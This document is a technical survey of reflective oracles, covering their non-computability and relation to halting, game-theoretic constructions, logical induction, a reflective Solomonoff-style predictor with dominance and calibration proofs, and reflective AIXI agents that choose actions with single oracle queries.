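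One lemma in the 2016 proof, that a machine's output probabilities in the test never fall from one level to the next, is false as stated. For example, if a value moves from 1/2 at k = 3 to 7/16 at k = 4, the probability of receiving the answer 1 falls from 7/16 to 13/32. Wyeth and colleagues use a margin of 2^(−k), twice the original, which makes the lemma true. With the larger margin, 3/8 and 5/8 also pass for the liar machine at k = 3. At k = 4 only 7/16, 1/2 and 9/16 pass, and the range keeps halving, so the limit is still 1/2.

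Wyeth and colleagues also extend the search to machines with more than two outputs, where the cut-offs for all outputs must sum to 1. The test then rejects a draft whose answers make that sum impossible. For example, if a draft answers 0 at threshold 0.3 for each of three outputs, each cut-off is at most 0.3, so the sum is at most 0.9.

The oracle that the search finds depends on the order in which it tries candidate answers. For example, if a machine outputs the oracle's answer about itself unchanged, then 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent answers. If the query about this machine is first on the list, a search that tries low values first settles on 0, and one that tries high values first settles on 1. Two programs that separately approximate an oracle therefore need to use the same search order, or they may converge to different oracles.

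### Why no reflective oracle is computable

One might hope for a better procedure that also determines when its answers are accurate. There is none, for any reflective oracle. Suppose that a program could estimate the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle O to any requested precision. By the recursion theorem, we can write a machine D that does the following:

1. D considers the query "does D output 1 with probability above 1/2?" and uses the program to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1.
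2. If the estimate is above 1/2, D outputs 0. Otherwise D outputs 1.

D always halts and always gives the same output, so O must answer this query correctly with certainty. If D outputs 1, the true probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 2/3, so D outputs 0, a contradiction. If D outputs 0, the true probability is 0 and the estimate is at most 1/3, so D outputs 1, again a contradiction.

The liar machine does not lead to a contradiction because it samples an answer, which can differ from run to run, whereas D calculates the probability itself, which is the same on every run. Letting the program flip coins would not help, because the output probabilities of a coin-flipping program that always halts can be estimated, so D would still exist.

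Therefore, no program can compute how long the search takes to settle at each level. With such a program, one could wait until level k was final and read off every answer probability to within 2^(−k).

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

No reflective oracle is computable, so each one is stronger in some respect than any program. Only some are strong enough to solve the halting problem.

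A machine T decides halting with an oracle O if, for every ordinary program n, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 when n halts and 0 with probability above 1/2 when n does not. Leike and colleagues conclude that no single machine decides halting with every reflective oracle. Their argument proves the stronger result that if O is a limit-computable reflective oracle, no machine decides halting with O, even one designed for O.

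1. Suppose that T decides halting with O. Then O's answer to the query about T, input n and threshold 1/2 is certainly 1 if n halts and certainly 0 if not. Machines with O therefore have a halting oracle.
2. Since O is limit computable, a machine with a halting oracle can compute O's answer probabilities to within 1/3, by checking after each estimate whether any later one is more than 1/3 away.
3. The machine D from the last proof can now work out its estimate in this way. It still always halts with a fixed output, and it still contradicts O.

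The wording of the original result needs a small correction. It requires only that T output 1 with probability below 1/2 when n never halts. An ordinary machine can meet this condition by running n and outputting 1 if n halts, since it outputs nothing if n never halts. The proof requires T to output 0 in that case.

The argument covers only limit-computable reflective oracles, and some others can decide halting. For each program n, let Lₙ be a machine that contains n as a label, ignores it, and loops for ever without querying the oracle. Any cut-off is permitted for Lₙ, so we can set it to 3/4 if n halts and 1/4 if it doesn't. A reflective oracle with these cut-offs exists by Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem on answers fixed in advance. A machine with this oracle can decide whether n halts by asking about Lₙ at threshold 1/2.

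The same machine is useless with most other reflective oracles, whose answers about Lₙ have nothing to do with n. The free answers can encode any set of whole numbers, not only information about halting, so there is no upper limit on how hard a reflective oracle can be to compute. A machine with any reflective oracle can sample every distribution whose string probabilities are estimable. Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether any other distribution can be sampled with all reflective oracles.

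A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot reveal which programs halt, because it also has to be right about machines that use its answers. If it did, those machines could calculate its answers and do the opposite. A weaker oracle that answers questions only about ordinary programs is limit computable and still decides halting. It reports the output of any program that outputs 0 or 1, and reports 0 for any program that loops. We can use it to decide whether a program n halts by asking about the program that runs n and then outputs 1.

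### Finite sets of queries as games

If we need answers to only finitely many queries, we can sometimes calculate them. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a set of n queries about machines that halt with probability 1. The set must be closed, meaning that these machines make only queries in the set, whatever answers they receive. It must also be bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than B oracle calls. They turn any such set into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. The game's equilibria give the oracle's answers.

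Each query has one main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. If the main player chooses 0, its payoff is the threshold p. If it chooses 1, its expected payoff is the probability that the machine in the query outputs 1. The main player's equilibrium conditions are exactly those for a reflective oracle: it always chooses 1 if this probability is above p, always chooses 0 if it is below p, and may randomise if they are equal.

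Because repeated queries need independent answers, each main player has B copies, which supply the answers to up to B calls. To make a copy randomise with the same probability as its main player, the game gives each copy an opponent, called an auxiliary player:

- The copy wins 1 if its choice matches the auxiliary player's.
- The auxiliary player wins 1 if its choice matches the main player's and the copy's does not.

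Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability a and the copy chooses 1 with probability c. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is (1 − a)c from choosing 0 and a(1 − c) from choosing 1. If c > a, choosing 0 is better. The copy then also does best by always choosing 0, so c = 0, which contradicts c > a. If c < a, the auxiliary player chooses 1 and so does the copy, so c = 1, which contradicts c < a. Therefore c = a in every equilibrium.

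For the machine that queries the oracle twice about itself and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, n = 1 and B = 2. The game then has five players: one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. Its equilibrium gives a = 1/√2, the answer probability that consistency requires for this machine.

Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so the finite case does not need the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Any algorithm that finds equilibria can also find the answers, though in general only approximately, because they may be irrational numbers, as in this example.

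This is consistent with the proof that no reflective oracle is computable, because the method applies only to machines that halt. To write down the payoffs, we have to run each machine to the end under every combination of answers. A machine that tried to build the game, solve it and contradict the answer about itself would have to run itself to build the game, so it would never halt.

### Oracles for machines with limited time

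The finite case suggests a computable substitute for a reflective oracle. For a fixed number C, the substitute must answer correctly only about machines that finish within C steps and only for queries of at most C symbols. It can answer 0 to all other queries. Since a machine must write out its queries one symbol at a time, it cannot make a longer query within C steps. There are then finitely many queries to consider, each involving at most C oracle calls, so one can turn them into a game and solve it.

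Because C is the same for every machine, a chain of machines that query the oracle about one another can no longer carry out arbitrarily long calculations. Each machine has to pass on the current contents of memory in its query, and a query can be at most C symbols long. Such an oracle can still help a fast machine solve any problem that needs only about C symbols of memory, even if solving it directly would take far more than C steps.

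A single query to a reflective oracle can also reveal whether a puzzle has a solution. Suppose any solution would be 50 bits long and easy to check. A machine can guess 50 random bits and output 1 if they solve the puzzle. It outputs 1 with probability at least 2^(−50) if a solution exists and with probability 0 otherwise, so it is enough to ask the oracle whether that probability is above 2^(−51).

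However, the oracle may answer anything about machines that run for longer than C steps, including the program that calculates the oracle's own answers. This exception allows the oracle to be computable without contradiction, but an agent with such an oracle cannot rely on it to predict an agent that has more time. The calculation is also far beyond any real computer. With C = 100 and queries written in bits, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible queries, and the game could have more than 10³² players.

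### Logical induction

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Like a reflective oracle, it gives sensible probabilities to statements about itself, but it is computable and uses no randomness.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a gap in probability theory. A reasoner that obeys the standard rules must be certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of, so it cannot be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even if it has not calculated the digit. The paper is a short account of *Logical Induction* (2016), which presents the logical induction algorithm.

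Each day, the algorithm publishes a probability for each of finitely many sentences in a formal language. These probabilities act as prices. A share in a sentence costs its probability in dollars and pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of established sentences. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues report that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

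For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. If that price is 0.4, the sentence is true and a trader can pay 40 cents for something worth a dollar. If it is 0.6, the sentence is false and a trader can profit by selling. These trades push the price on day n towards 0.5 as n grows.

A reflective oracle handles the liar machine by tossing a fair coin, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 from the start. The logical inductor instead sets a definite price each day, without tossing a coin. A price of 0.499, for example, makes the sentence true. A trader that bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every other price would win every day. The definition excludes this trader because orders must depend continuously on prices, so a tiny change in price may cause only a tiny change in the order. The oracle avoids the paradox because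 it may give any answer when a probability equals the threshold, and the inductor avoids it because traders cannot act on arbitrarily small differences in price.

A logical inductor's beliefs about itself are imprecise in the same way. If its price for some sentence is 0.6, its confidence that this price lies between 0.5 and 0.7 approaches certainty over the days. There is no such guarantee when a price lies too close to the edge of the range.

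Reflective oracles and logical inductors also differ on programs that may not halt. A reflective oracle answers correctly from the start about every machine that halts with probability 1, but its answers about a looping machine can be arbitrary. A logical inductor learns patterns in how programs behave. If an efficient program can generate an endless list of programs that all halt, the inductor's probability that the nth one halts approaches 1 as n grows. If the listed programs all run for ever, its probability that the nth one halts within any computable time limit approaches 0. But if a program runs for ever and this cannot be proved from the theorem prover's axioms, the inductor's probability that it ever halts stays above 0 even in the limit.

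These results do not bound the error on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on convergence speed. They also acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions, even about which question to work on next.

Kusum compares the calibration of predictors built with a reflective oracle and logical inductors, meaning whether events given a probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. She proves that for a predictor built with a reflective oracle, the average difference between outcomes and predictions converges to zero on every sequence, even if one counts only predictions in a chosen range, as long as there are enough of them. For logical inductors, the corresponding general theorem shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and convergence requires an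 extra condition on feedback. Part of this difference arises because Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it has to predict the next, while a logical inductor may not receive the truth value of a sentence for a very long time.

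## A universal predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture M, because such a program could also produce a sequence that defeats them. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle because it may answer at random when a forecast is exactly 1/2. In the paper that defined reflective oracles, Fallenstein and colleagues suggested that a Solomonoff-style predictor could therefore run on the same kind of machine as its hypotheses, and so predict an environment that contains it.

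### The reflective class

Fix one reflective oracle O. The reflective class consists of the completed distributions of all the next-symbol machines that can query O.

Solomonoff's class had to include semimeasures so that a program could list its members. Kusum points out that in the reflective class, completion turns every machine's output probabilities into a full probability distribution. A machine with O can compute the probabilities of every member to any precision. Conversely, a distribution belongs to the class if a machine with O can compute its next-bit probabilities to any precision and they sum to 1 after every history.

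To build a universal predictor, give each member ν of the class a positive weight w(ν), with a total of at most 1, and let

W(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

W dominates every ν in the class because W(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x). But prediction requires the ratio W(xa)/W(x) for each next bit a, and it is not obvious that a machine with O can produce bits with those probabilities. Researchers have found three ways to deal with the ratio.

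### Rejection sampling

In their 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues presented a predictor that never has to divide. Given a history x, it works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis ν at random, with probability w(ν).
2. Accept ν with probability ν(x). One way to do this is to let ν generate bits one at a time and reject it at the first bit that differs from x.
3. If ν passes, draw the next bit from ν and output it. Otherwise start again.

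Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with weight 3/4 and "always 1" with weight 1/4, and the history is 111. In each round, the predictor draws and accepts the coin with probability 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/32, and "always 1" with probability 1/4 × 1 = 8/32. The accepted hypothesis is therefore the coin with probability 3/11 and "always 1" with probability 8/11, which matches Bayes' rule. The predictor outputs 1 with probability 19/22, or about 0.86.

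The average number of rounds is 1/W(x), which is about 3 in this example but 2¹⁰⁰ for a history with W(x) = 2^(−100). The predictor still halts with probability 1, so completion leaves it unchanged. It therefore belongs to the reflective class, and its distribution is exactly W.

The method works only if a machine can sample hypotheses with the right probabilities, so the weights must be estimable and sum to 1. A comment on the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* notes that this excludes the weights 2^(−K(ν)) usual in Solomonoff induction. They sum to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Their advantage is that they give every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight it would get under any other lower semicomputable weighting.

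If the machine drew from these weights anyway and looped with the leftover probability, the predictor would no longer dominate its class. Suppose the weights sum to 0.9, so each round has a 0.1 chance of getting stuck in a loop. For a history with W(x) = 2^(−20), the chance of accepting a hypothesis before getting stuck is W(x)/(W(x) + 0.1), or about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of the forecast would then come from the arbitrary way the oracle completes looping machines.

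### The completed mixture

In 2016, Leike and colleagues again used division, but with a different denominator. Their mixture assigns probability W(xa)/R(x) to the next bit a, where R is the mixture's own completion.

In the original ratio, as with M, a rising estimate of W(x) lowers the estimate of the ratio, and a machine cannot in general sample from estimates that both rise and fall. But a binary search bounds R(x) from above and below, so we can make the estimates of W(xa)/R(x) rise steadily, and some machine with O can sample from them.

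R appears in the definition of the mixture that it completes, but Leike and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because the forecast after x uses R only on x itself, and R(x) depends only on forecasts after shorter histories. But completion is a property of a particular program, so the program that samples the mixture has to query the oracle about its own code. The 2016 paper leaves this step implicit.

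### A program that asks the oracle about itself

Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing step with the recursion theorem. Their program, Q, does the following on history x:

1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It uses binary search to ask the oracle for the completed forecasts of Q after each shorter history, and multiplies them to estimate R(x).
3. It approximates W(x0)/R(x) and W(x1)/R(x) from below and samples a bit with those probabilities. With any leftover probability, it loops.

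Q asks the oracle about Q but never runs Q, so there is no regress.

For example, suppose the weights sum to 0.8, with W(0) = 0.5, W(1) = 0.3, W(10) = 0.1 and W(11) = 0.2. The oracle may choose any completed forecast that the looping probability allows. One possibility is:

| History | Q outputs 0 | Q outputs 1 | Q loops | Completed forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
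| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The second row uses R(1) = 0.4 as the denominator, so after a first 1, Q outputs another 1 with probability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The completed probability of 11 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, more than W(11). Rescaling W would have given a first forecast of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 rather than 0.4, so R is not simply a rescaled W.

R belongs to the reflective class because it is the completion of a machine with O. To prove that it also dominates the class, we show by induction on length that R(x) ≥ W(x) for every string x:

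1. For the empty string, R is 1 and W is the sum of the weights, which is at most 1.
2. Suppose R(x) ≥ W(x). Every member of the class is a full probability distribution, so W(x0) + W(x1) = W(x). The two probabilities that Q aims for therefore sum to W(x)/R(x), which is at most 1, and Q can output each bit with exactly the intended probability.
3. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so R's forecast for the next bit a is at least W(xa)/R(x). Multiplying by R(x) gives R(xa) ≥ W(xa).

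So R(x) ≥ W(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every ν in the class. The denominator is never 0, because the class contains the fair coin, which gives every string positive probability. If the weights sum to 1, Q never loops and R equals W.

The oracle's arbitrary choices in completing Q can distort individual forecasts, but they cannot break dominance, because completion only adds probability.

The induction uses only the facts that W is a semimeasure and that a machine with O can approximate it from below. Solomonoff's M has both properties, so the same program with M in place of W produces a member of the reflective class that dominates M. R dominates that member, so R also dominates M and every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

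An environment designed to defeat R asks the oracle whether R's forecast of 1 is above 1/2, and writes the opposite of the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues remark that one could do this to a real predictor. The environment is a machine with O, so it has some weight, say 2^(−50). Whenever R's forecast is not exactly 1/2, the environment is certain to write the bit R considers less likely, so R's probability for the sequence falls by more than half while the environment's probability does not fall. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the environment's probabilities do at least as well as R's on average. Since R's probability for the sequence is always at least 2^(−50) times the environment's, forecasts other than 1/2 occur fewer than 50 times on average. From some point on, R always forecasts exactly 1/2, and the environment's true probability of writing 1 converges to 1/2.

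The reflective predictor is still not usable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers the objection that nobody can build an AI system on predictions that no algorithm can compute, and the same objection applies to the reflective predictor. If its oracle is limit computable, its forecasts are limit computable too, so they have the same level of computability as M's.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

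Dominance guarantees good predictions if the whole sequence comes from some hypothesis in the class, but often only part of a sequence follows a rule. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but if no program can generate the odd-numbered bits, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence.

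Classification tasks have the same form. A predictor might receive images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label. A short program may be able to label the images even if their source has no simple description.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M can fail on repeated bits. They use M's own predictions to choose the odd bits so that the probability M gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. M keeps giving substantial probability to the sequence being about to end, rather than to the wrong bit. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) suspect that the failure depends on which universal semimeasure one uses.

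Rescaling M's predictions so that they sum to 1 solves the problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic rule of this kind, provided a program can tell, after any history, whether the rule fixes the next bit and, if so, what it is. Their proof compares two ways of producing a string:

- A program that breaks the rule reveals itself at its first wrong bit, so one can cut off its output there. Its output is then a finite string that marks its own end. The total probability of producing a given string of this kind is 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the string's shortest self-delimiting description.
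- M gives the correct continuation much more than this. A program for it need not specify where the string ends, and along any infinite sequence the ratio of 2^(−K(x)) to M(x) shrinks to zero.

The wrong bit's share of the forecast therefore also shrinks to zero. The last fact about the ratio came from an unpublished proof, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. They instead prove that if a program of k bits can check the rule, the sum of the squared errors on the bits the rule fixes is finite, and at most of order k⁴ · 4ᵏ. Because the sum is finite, the errors converge to zero.

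The reflective predictor R also learns such rules, and Kusum's proof is shorter. For repeated bits, let H be the hypothesis that copies R's forecasts at odd positions and repeats the previous bit with certainty at even positions. Leike and Hutter used the same construction, with M in place of R, to show that M is not in the next-symbol class. H is in the reflective class because a machine with O can compute R's forecasts, so H has some weight w > 0.

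On any sequence that obeys the rule, R and H assign the same probabilities to the odd bits. The ratio R(x)/H(x) is therefore the product of the probabilities that R assigns to the correct even bits, and by dominance it never falls below w. These probabilities must converge to 1, because otherwise their product would fall to 0. This holds whoever chooses the odd bits, even if they know R fully.

The argument also limits R's total error. If w is 2^(−20), R gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. For the same w, the probabilities it gives to the wrong value of each even bit sum to at most 20 ln 2, or about 14. In general, the limit on this sum is proportional to the length of the rule's description, plus a constant.

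Rescaled M has no such guarantee. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable rule the sum of its errors is unbounded, although it grows slowly. For infinitely many lengths n, some string of length n that obeys the rule has a total error of order log n/(log log n)² or more. They do not know whether the exponential bound on squared errors can be improved for rules in general, but they reduce it to about k³(log k)⁴ for classifiers with a fixed computable bound on running time. They note that a predictor which takes the inputs as given, and assigns probabilities only to the labels, avoids the unbounded sum.

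### Rules that give a range of probabilities

Many rules are less definite. A forecaster might know only that when the air pressure falls, the chance of rain the next day is between 0.6 and 0.8. Such an *incomplete model* is compatible with many distributions, including uncomputable ones. Vanessa Kosoy formalised incomplete models in 2017 as convex sets of distributions and constructed a forecaster that learns them. Kusum proves that R itself learns them when they take the form of computable intervals, and bounds its error.

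Let l(x) and u(x) be computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1 after history x. Where the model is silent, the limits are 0 and 1. Let μ be any distribution that respects them, and let dₜ be the distance from R's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside. Kusum's theorem states that

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2

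where the expectation is under μ, K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model or on μ. So with probability 1, the distance converges to zero. The expected number of steps at which it exceeds ε is at most (K(l, u) + C) ln 2/(2ε²). If K(l, u) + C is 100 bits and ε is 0.1, that is about 3,500 steps.

The proof again builds a comparison hypothesis from R's own forecasts:

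1. Let H use R's forecast if it lies in the permitted interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval. With the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, H changes a forecast of 0.3 to 0.6 but leaves 0.7 alone.
2. A machine that can compute R's forecasts and the two limits can compute H, so H belongs to the reflective class. Its description needs only a fixed number of bits beyond those for l and u. By dominance, ln(H(x)/R(x)) never exceeds (K(l, u) + C) ln 2, on any string.
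3. Whenever R's forecast is outside the interval, H gains on R on average, because the true probability lies at or beyond the end to which H moved. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the average gain in ln(H/R) is at least 2dₜ². For example, if the true probability is 0.75, R forecasts 0.3 and H forecasts 0.6, the average gain is about 0.38, while 2dₜ² is 0.18.
4. The expected total gain cannot exceed the limit in step 2, which gives the theorem.

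A deterministic rule is the special case in which the interval shrinks to 0 or 1 at the bits the rule fixes. If the interval shrinks to another number, the rule is stochastic. For example, each even bit might repeat the one before it with probability 0.9, while the odd bits remain arbitrary. The theorem implies that, with probability 1, R's forecasts on the even bits converge to the correct probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether rescaled M can also learn stochastic rules. Kusum's result does not settle this, because her comparison hypothesis relies on the reflective oracle, and the question remains open.

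Kusum extends the theorem to rules about the next m bits, such as "the chance of at least one 1 in the next seven bits is above 0.9". The limit on the squared errors is then roughly m times larger. Her proof splits the steps into m interleaved series, so that the blocks of m bits within each series do not overlap, and applies the earlier argument to each.

### Calibration

A Bayesian expects to be calibrated if the data come from its own prior, whereas R is calibrated, in a slightly weaker sense, on every sequence. Kusum's proof of this also uses comparison hypotheses.

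Let pₜ be the probability R forecasts for a 1 at step t, and let bₜ be the bit that follows. We can test only some forecasts, such as those near 0.7, by using a computable function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of bₜ − pₜ converges to zero.

Suppose instead that R kept forecasting 0.7 and 80% of the bits were 1. Someone could then profit by betting on 1 whenever the forecast is 0.7. Kusum turns this betting strategy into a hypothesis. For a small number y, the hypothesis multiplies R's probability for the next bit b by 1 + y(b − p), where p is the forecast. The two new probabilities still sum to 1, and a machine with O can compute them, so the hypothesis belongs to the class.

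With y = 0.05, the logarithm of the hypothesis's advantage over R would grow by at least 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05² = 0.0025 per forecast on average. If the hypothesis has weight 2^(−100), dominance limits the total growth to 100 ln 2, or about 69, so an error of this size could not persist for more than about 28,000 forecasts. Smaller values of y rule out smaller errors, and negative values rule out forecasts that are too high.

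The function that weights the forecasts must be continuous, so it cannot count every forecast below 1/2 in full and ignore the rest. An adversary could make R fail such a test by writing 1 whenever R's forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A continuous test can give full weight to forecasts below 0.49 and let the weight fall to zero at 0.5. Against the same adversary, all the bits it counts would still be 1s, so by Kusum's result its total weight must stay finite, and R can forecast less than 0.49 only finitely often. The same argument applies above 1/2 and to any smaller margin, so R's forecasts converge to 1/2, and about half the bits are 1s.

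### Computing the whole class from one predictor

Kusum's proofs use the fact that the reflective class contains every hypothesis a machine can compute from R's forecasts. A converse question is whether a machine can compute every hypothesis in the class from R's forecasts, without further use of the oracle.

Dominance alone does not guarantee this for distributions in general. For any distribution P that gives every string positive probability, Kusum constructs another distribution that is within a factor of 2 of P on every string, but that no program can compute from P's forecasts. Its forecasts differ from P's only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, where small changes encode the bits of an uncomputable sequence. Each of these histories ends at the first 0, so a sequence can begin with at most one of them, and at most one forecast along it changes.

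She then uses the same trick to store useful information. She numbers all pairs of a machine T and a history x. For the nth pair, she replaces R's forecast at the nth history in the list 0, 10, 110, … with 1/3 + p/3, where p is the completed probability that T outputs 1 on x. If p is 0.56, for example, the new forecast is 0.52. Anyone with access to the new predictor's forecasts can recover p by multiplying this forecast by 3 and subtracting 1.

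The new forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and only one of them can affect the probability of any string. The new predictor therefore gives each string at least a third of the probability that R gives it, so it still dominates the class. It also belongs to the class, because a machine with O can compute all its forecasts. The reflective class then consists of exactly those distributions that a program can compute from this predictor.

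Someone who only watched the predictor at work would learn almost none of this information, because each sequence passes through at most one of the histories that store it. To recover a hypothesis, they would have to ask the predictor for forecasts after histories that may never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor R contains enough information to compute the whole class, and whether some dominant member of the class lacks that information.

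## How an agent with a reflective oracle chooses actions

Unlike a predictor, which only has to forecast what comes next, an agent has to compare futures that depend on its own choice, in a world that may contain the agent. With a reflective oracle, it can find the better of two actions in a single query.

### Choosing between two actions with one query

Fallenstein and colleagues write the world as a program that takes the agent's action as input and returns an outcome. A utility function converts each outcome to a number between 0 and 1, and the agent should take the action with the higher expected utility. To find it, they define a comparison machine C. It runs the world once with action 1 and once with action 0, looks up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and outputs 1 with probability

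(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

The difference between the utilities is between −1 and 1, so this number is a valid probability. If the outcomes are random, C's probability of outputting 1 is the average of this number over all possible runs. It is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. For example, suppose action 1 yields utility 1 with probability 0.6 and utility 0 otherwise, while action 0 always yields 0.5. Then C outputs 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55.

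The agent asks the oracle whether C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the oracle's answer as its action. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle answers that query correctly.

In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If $0 has utility 0 and $20 has utility 1, then $15 has utility 0.75. C outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent gets $20. If utility 1 stood for $1,000 instead, the probability would be 0.4975, which is still below 0.5, so the oracle would still have to answer 0 with certainty.

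The agent makes one oracle call and stops, without running C or the world. If it ran them, and the world contained other agents that also ran the world, they might all run forever. Because each agent makes only one call, a world program can safely include any number of agents.

The world program can also include the agent's own code. To evaluate an action, Fallenstein and colleagues replace the agent's output with that action and leave the rest of the world unchanged. This is causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. If the world contains a second copy of the agent, the copy still takes the action given by its own oracle call.

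### Why precise calculation fails at ties

Suppose action 0 pays $15 for certain and action 1 pays $10 or $20 with equal probability. If utility is proportional to money, the actions are equally good, and C outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

An agent could instead use binary search to estimate the value of each action and take the action with the higher value. This works if the values differ. If they are equal, the ranges of possible values overlap at every precision, so an agent that waits for them to separate never acts. An agent that stops once each estimate is within 0.001 of the true value always acts, but it may take an action that is worse by up to 0.002.

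The single query avoids this problem. At a tie, the oracle may give either answer, and either answer selects a best action, so the agent can act at once without detecting that the values are equal.

It might seem simpler to add a fixed rule, such as "take action 0 if the values are equal". This fails in some worlds that contain the agent's program. Suppose the world runs that program a second time and pays 1 if the agent's action differs from the result, and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability that the agent takes action 1. Action 1 is then worth 1 − a, action 0 is worth a, and C outputs 1 with probability

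((1 − a) − a + 1)/2 = 1 − a

This is the same situation as the liar machine, so a must be 1/2. The two actions have equal value only because the agent takes each one half the time. With the fixed rule, it would always take action 0, and action 1 would then be better. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore describes random tie-breaking as essential for using reflective oracles.

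### Many actions and long futures

An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on. With ten actions this takes nine queries. If several actions tie for best, the order of comparison affects how often the agent takes each of them, but not how well it does.

In the full interaction cycle, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does later. With a geometric discount γ, the value of action a after history h in environment ν is

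V(h, a) = Σ ν(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γ · max V(hae, b)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward in e, and the maximum is over the next action b. The formula contains one maximum for each future step, and one might expect a tie at any of them to stop the calculation.

To calculate an action's value, the agent needs only the size of each maximum, not the action that attains it. If two estimates are each within 0.01 of the true values, the larger estimate is within 0.01 of the larger true value, even if it belongs to the wrong action. The agent can also stop the calculation after m steps, which changes the value by at most γᵐ, or about 1% for γ = 0.9 and m = 44. A machine that can estimate the percept probabilities can therefore estimate the value of each available action to any precision. With two actions and two percepts, it would have to consider about 3 × 10²⁶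 possible futures to look 44 steps ahead.

The agent needs an exact comparison only for its present choice, and the oracle supplies it. The agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(h, 1) − V(h, 0) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues use this method to prove that if a machine with oracle O can estimate an environment's probabilities, another machine with O follows an optimal policy for that environment. The policy is optimal after every history, including those it would never produce.

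The theorem also requires that a program can estimate the total discount weight of the remaining steps. A program can do this for geometric discounting with a rational γ, and for a fixed lifetime. Being able to compute the weight of each step is not enough, because that puts no limit on how much the remaining steps could add.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI is the agent that results when ν is a mixture ξ over the whole reflective class of environments. Each environment is a machine with the oracle O. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes a version in which the machine reads the history so far and any bits of the current observation it has already written, then outputs the next bit. The mixture ξ is the universal predictor for this class, with the agent's actions as an extra input. A machine with O can estimate ξ's probabilities, so by the theorem, a machine with O can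 also follow an optimal policy for ξ.

Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI is a machine of the same kind as its environments, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain a second reflective AIXI.

Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than exact AIXI, which is by default not limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues' results imply that reflective AIXI's action probabilities are limit computable if the reflective oracle is. When actions tie, estimates of these probabilities converge to whatever probabilities the oracle uses.

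The oracle does not help an agent explore. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may still avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs if it expects a mistake to cause permanent harm.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI makes a new plan at every step and then discards it. Practical game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this computation by training a policy to predict the moves their search will choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that takes this idea to its limit.

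Self-AIXI uses a mixture over environments, ξ, to predict percepts, and a mixture over policies, ζ, to predict its own actions from its past actions. For each available action, it calculates the reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and does not try to optimise later actions.

This can still lead to far-sighted behaviour. At first, the agent optimises only one step. As ζ learns to predict these improved actions, the expected rewards reflect them, so optimising a single step again is like planning two steps ahead. Each round of learning can extend this effective planning horizon further. In experiments with computable approximations, Catt and colleagues found that self-prediction did better than planning in three environments and equally well in two others.

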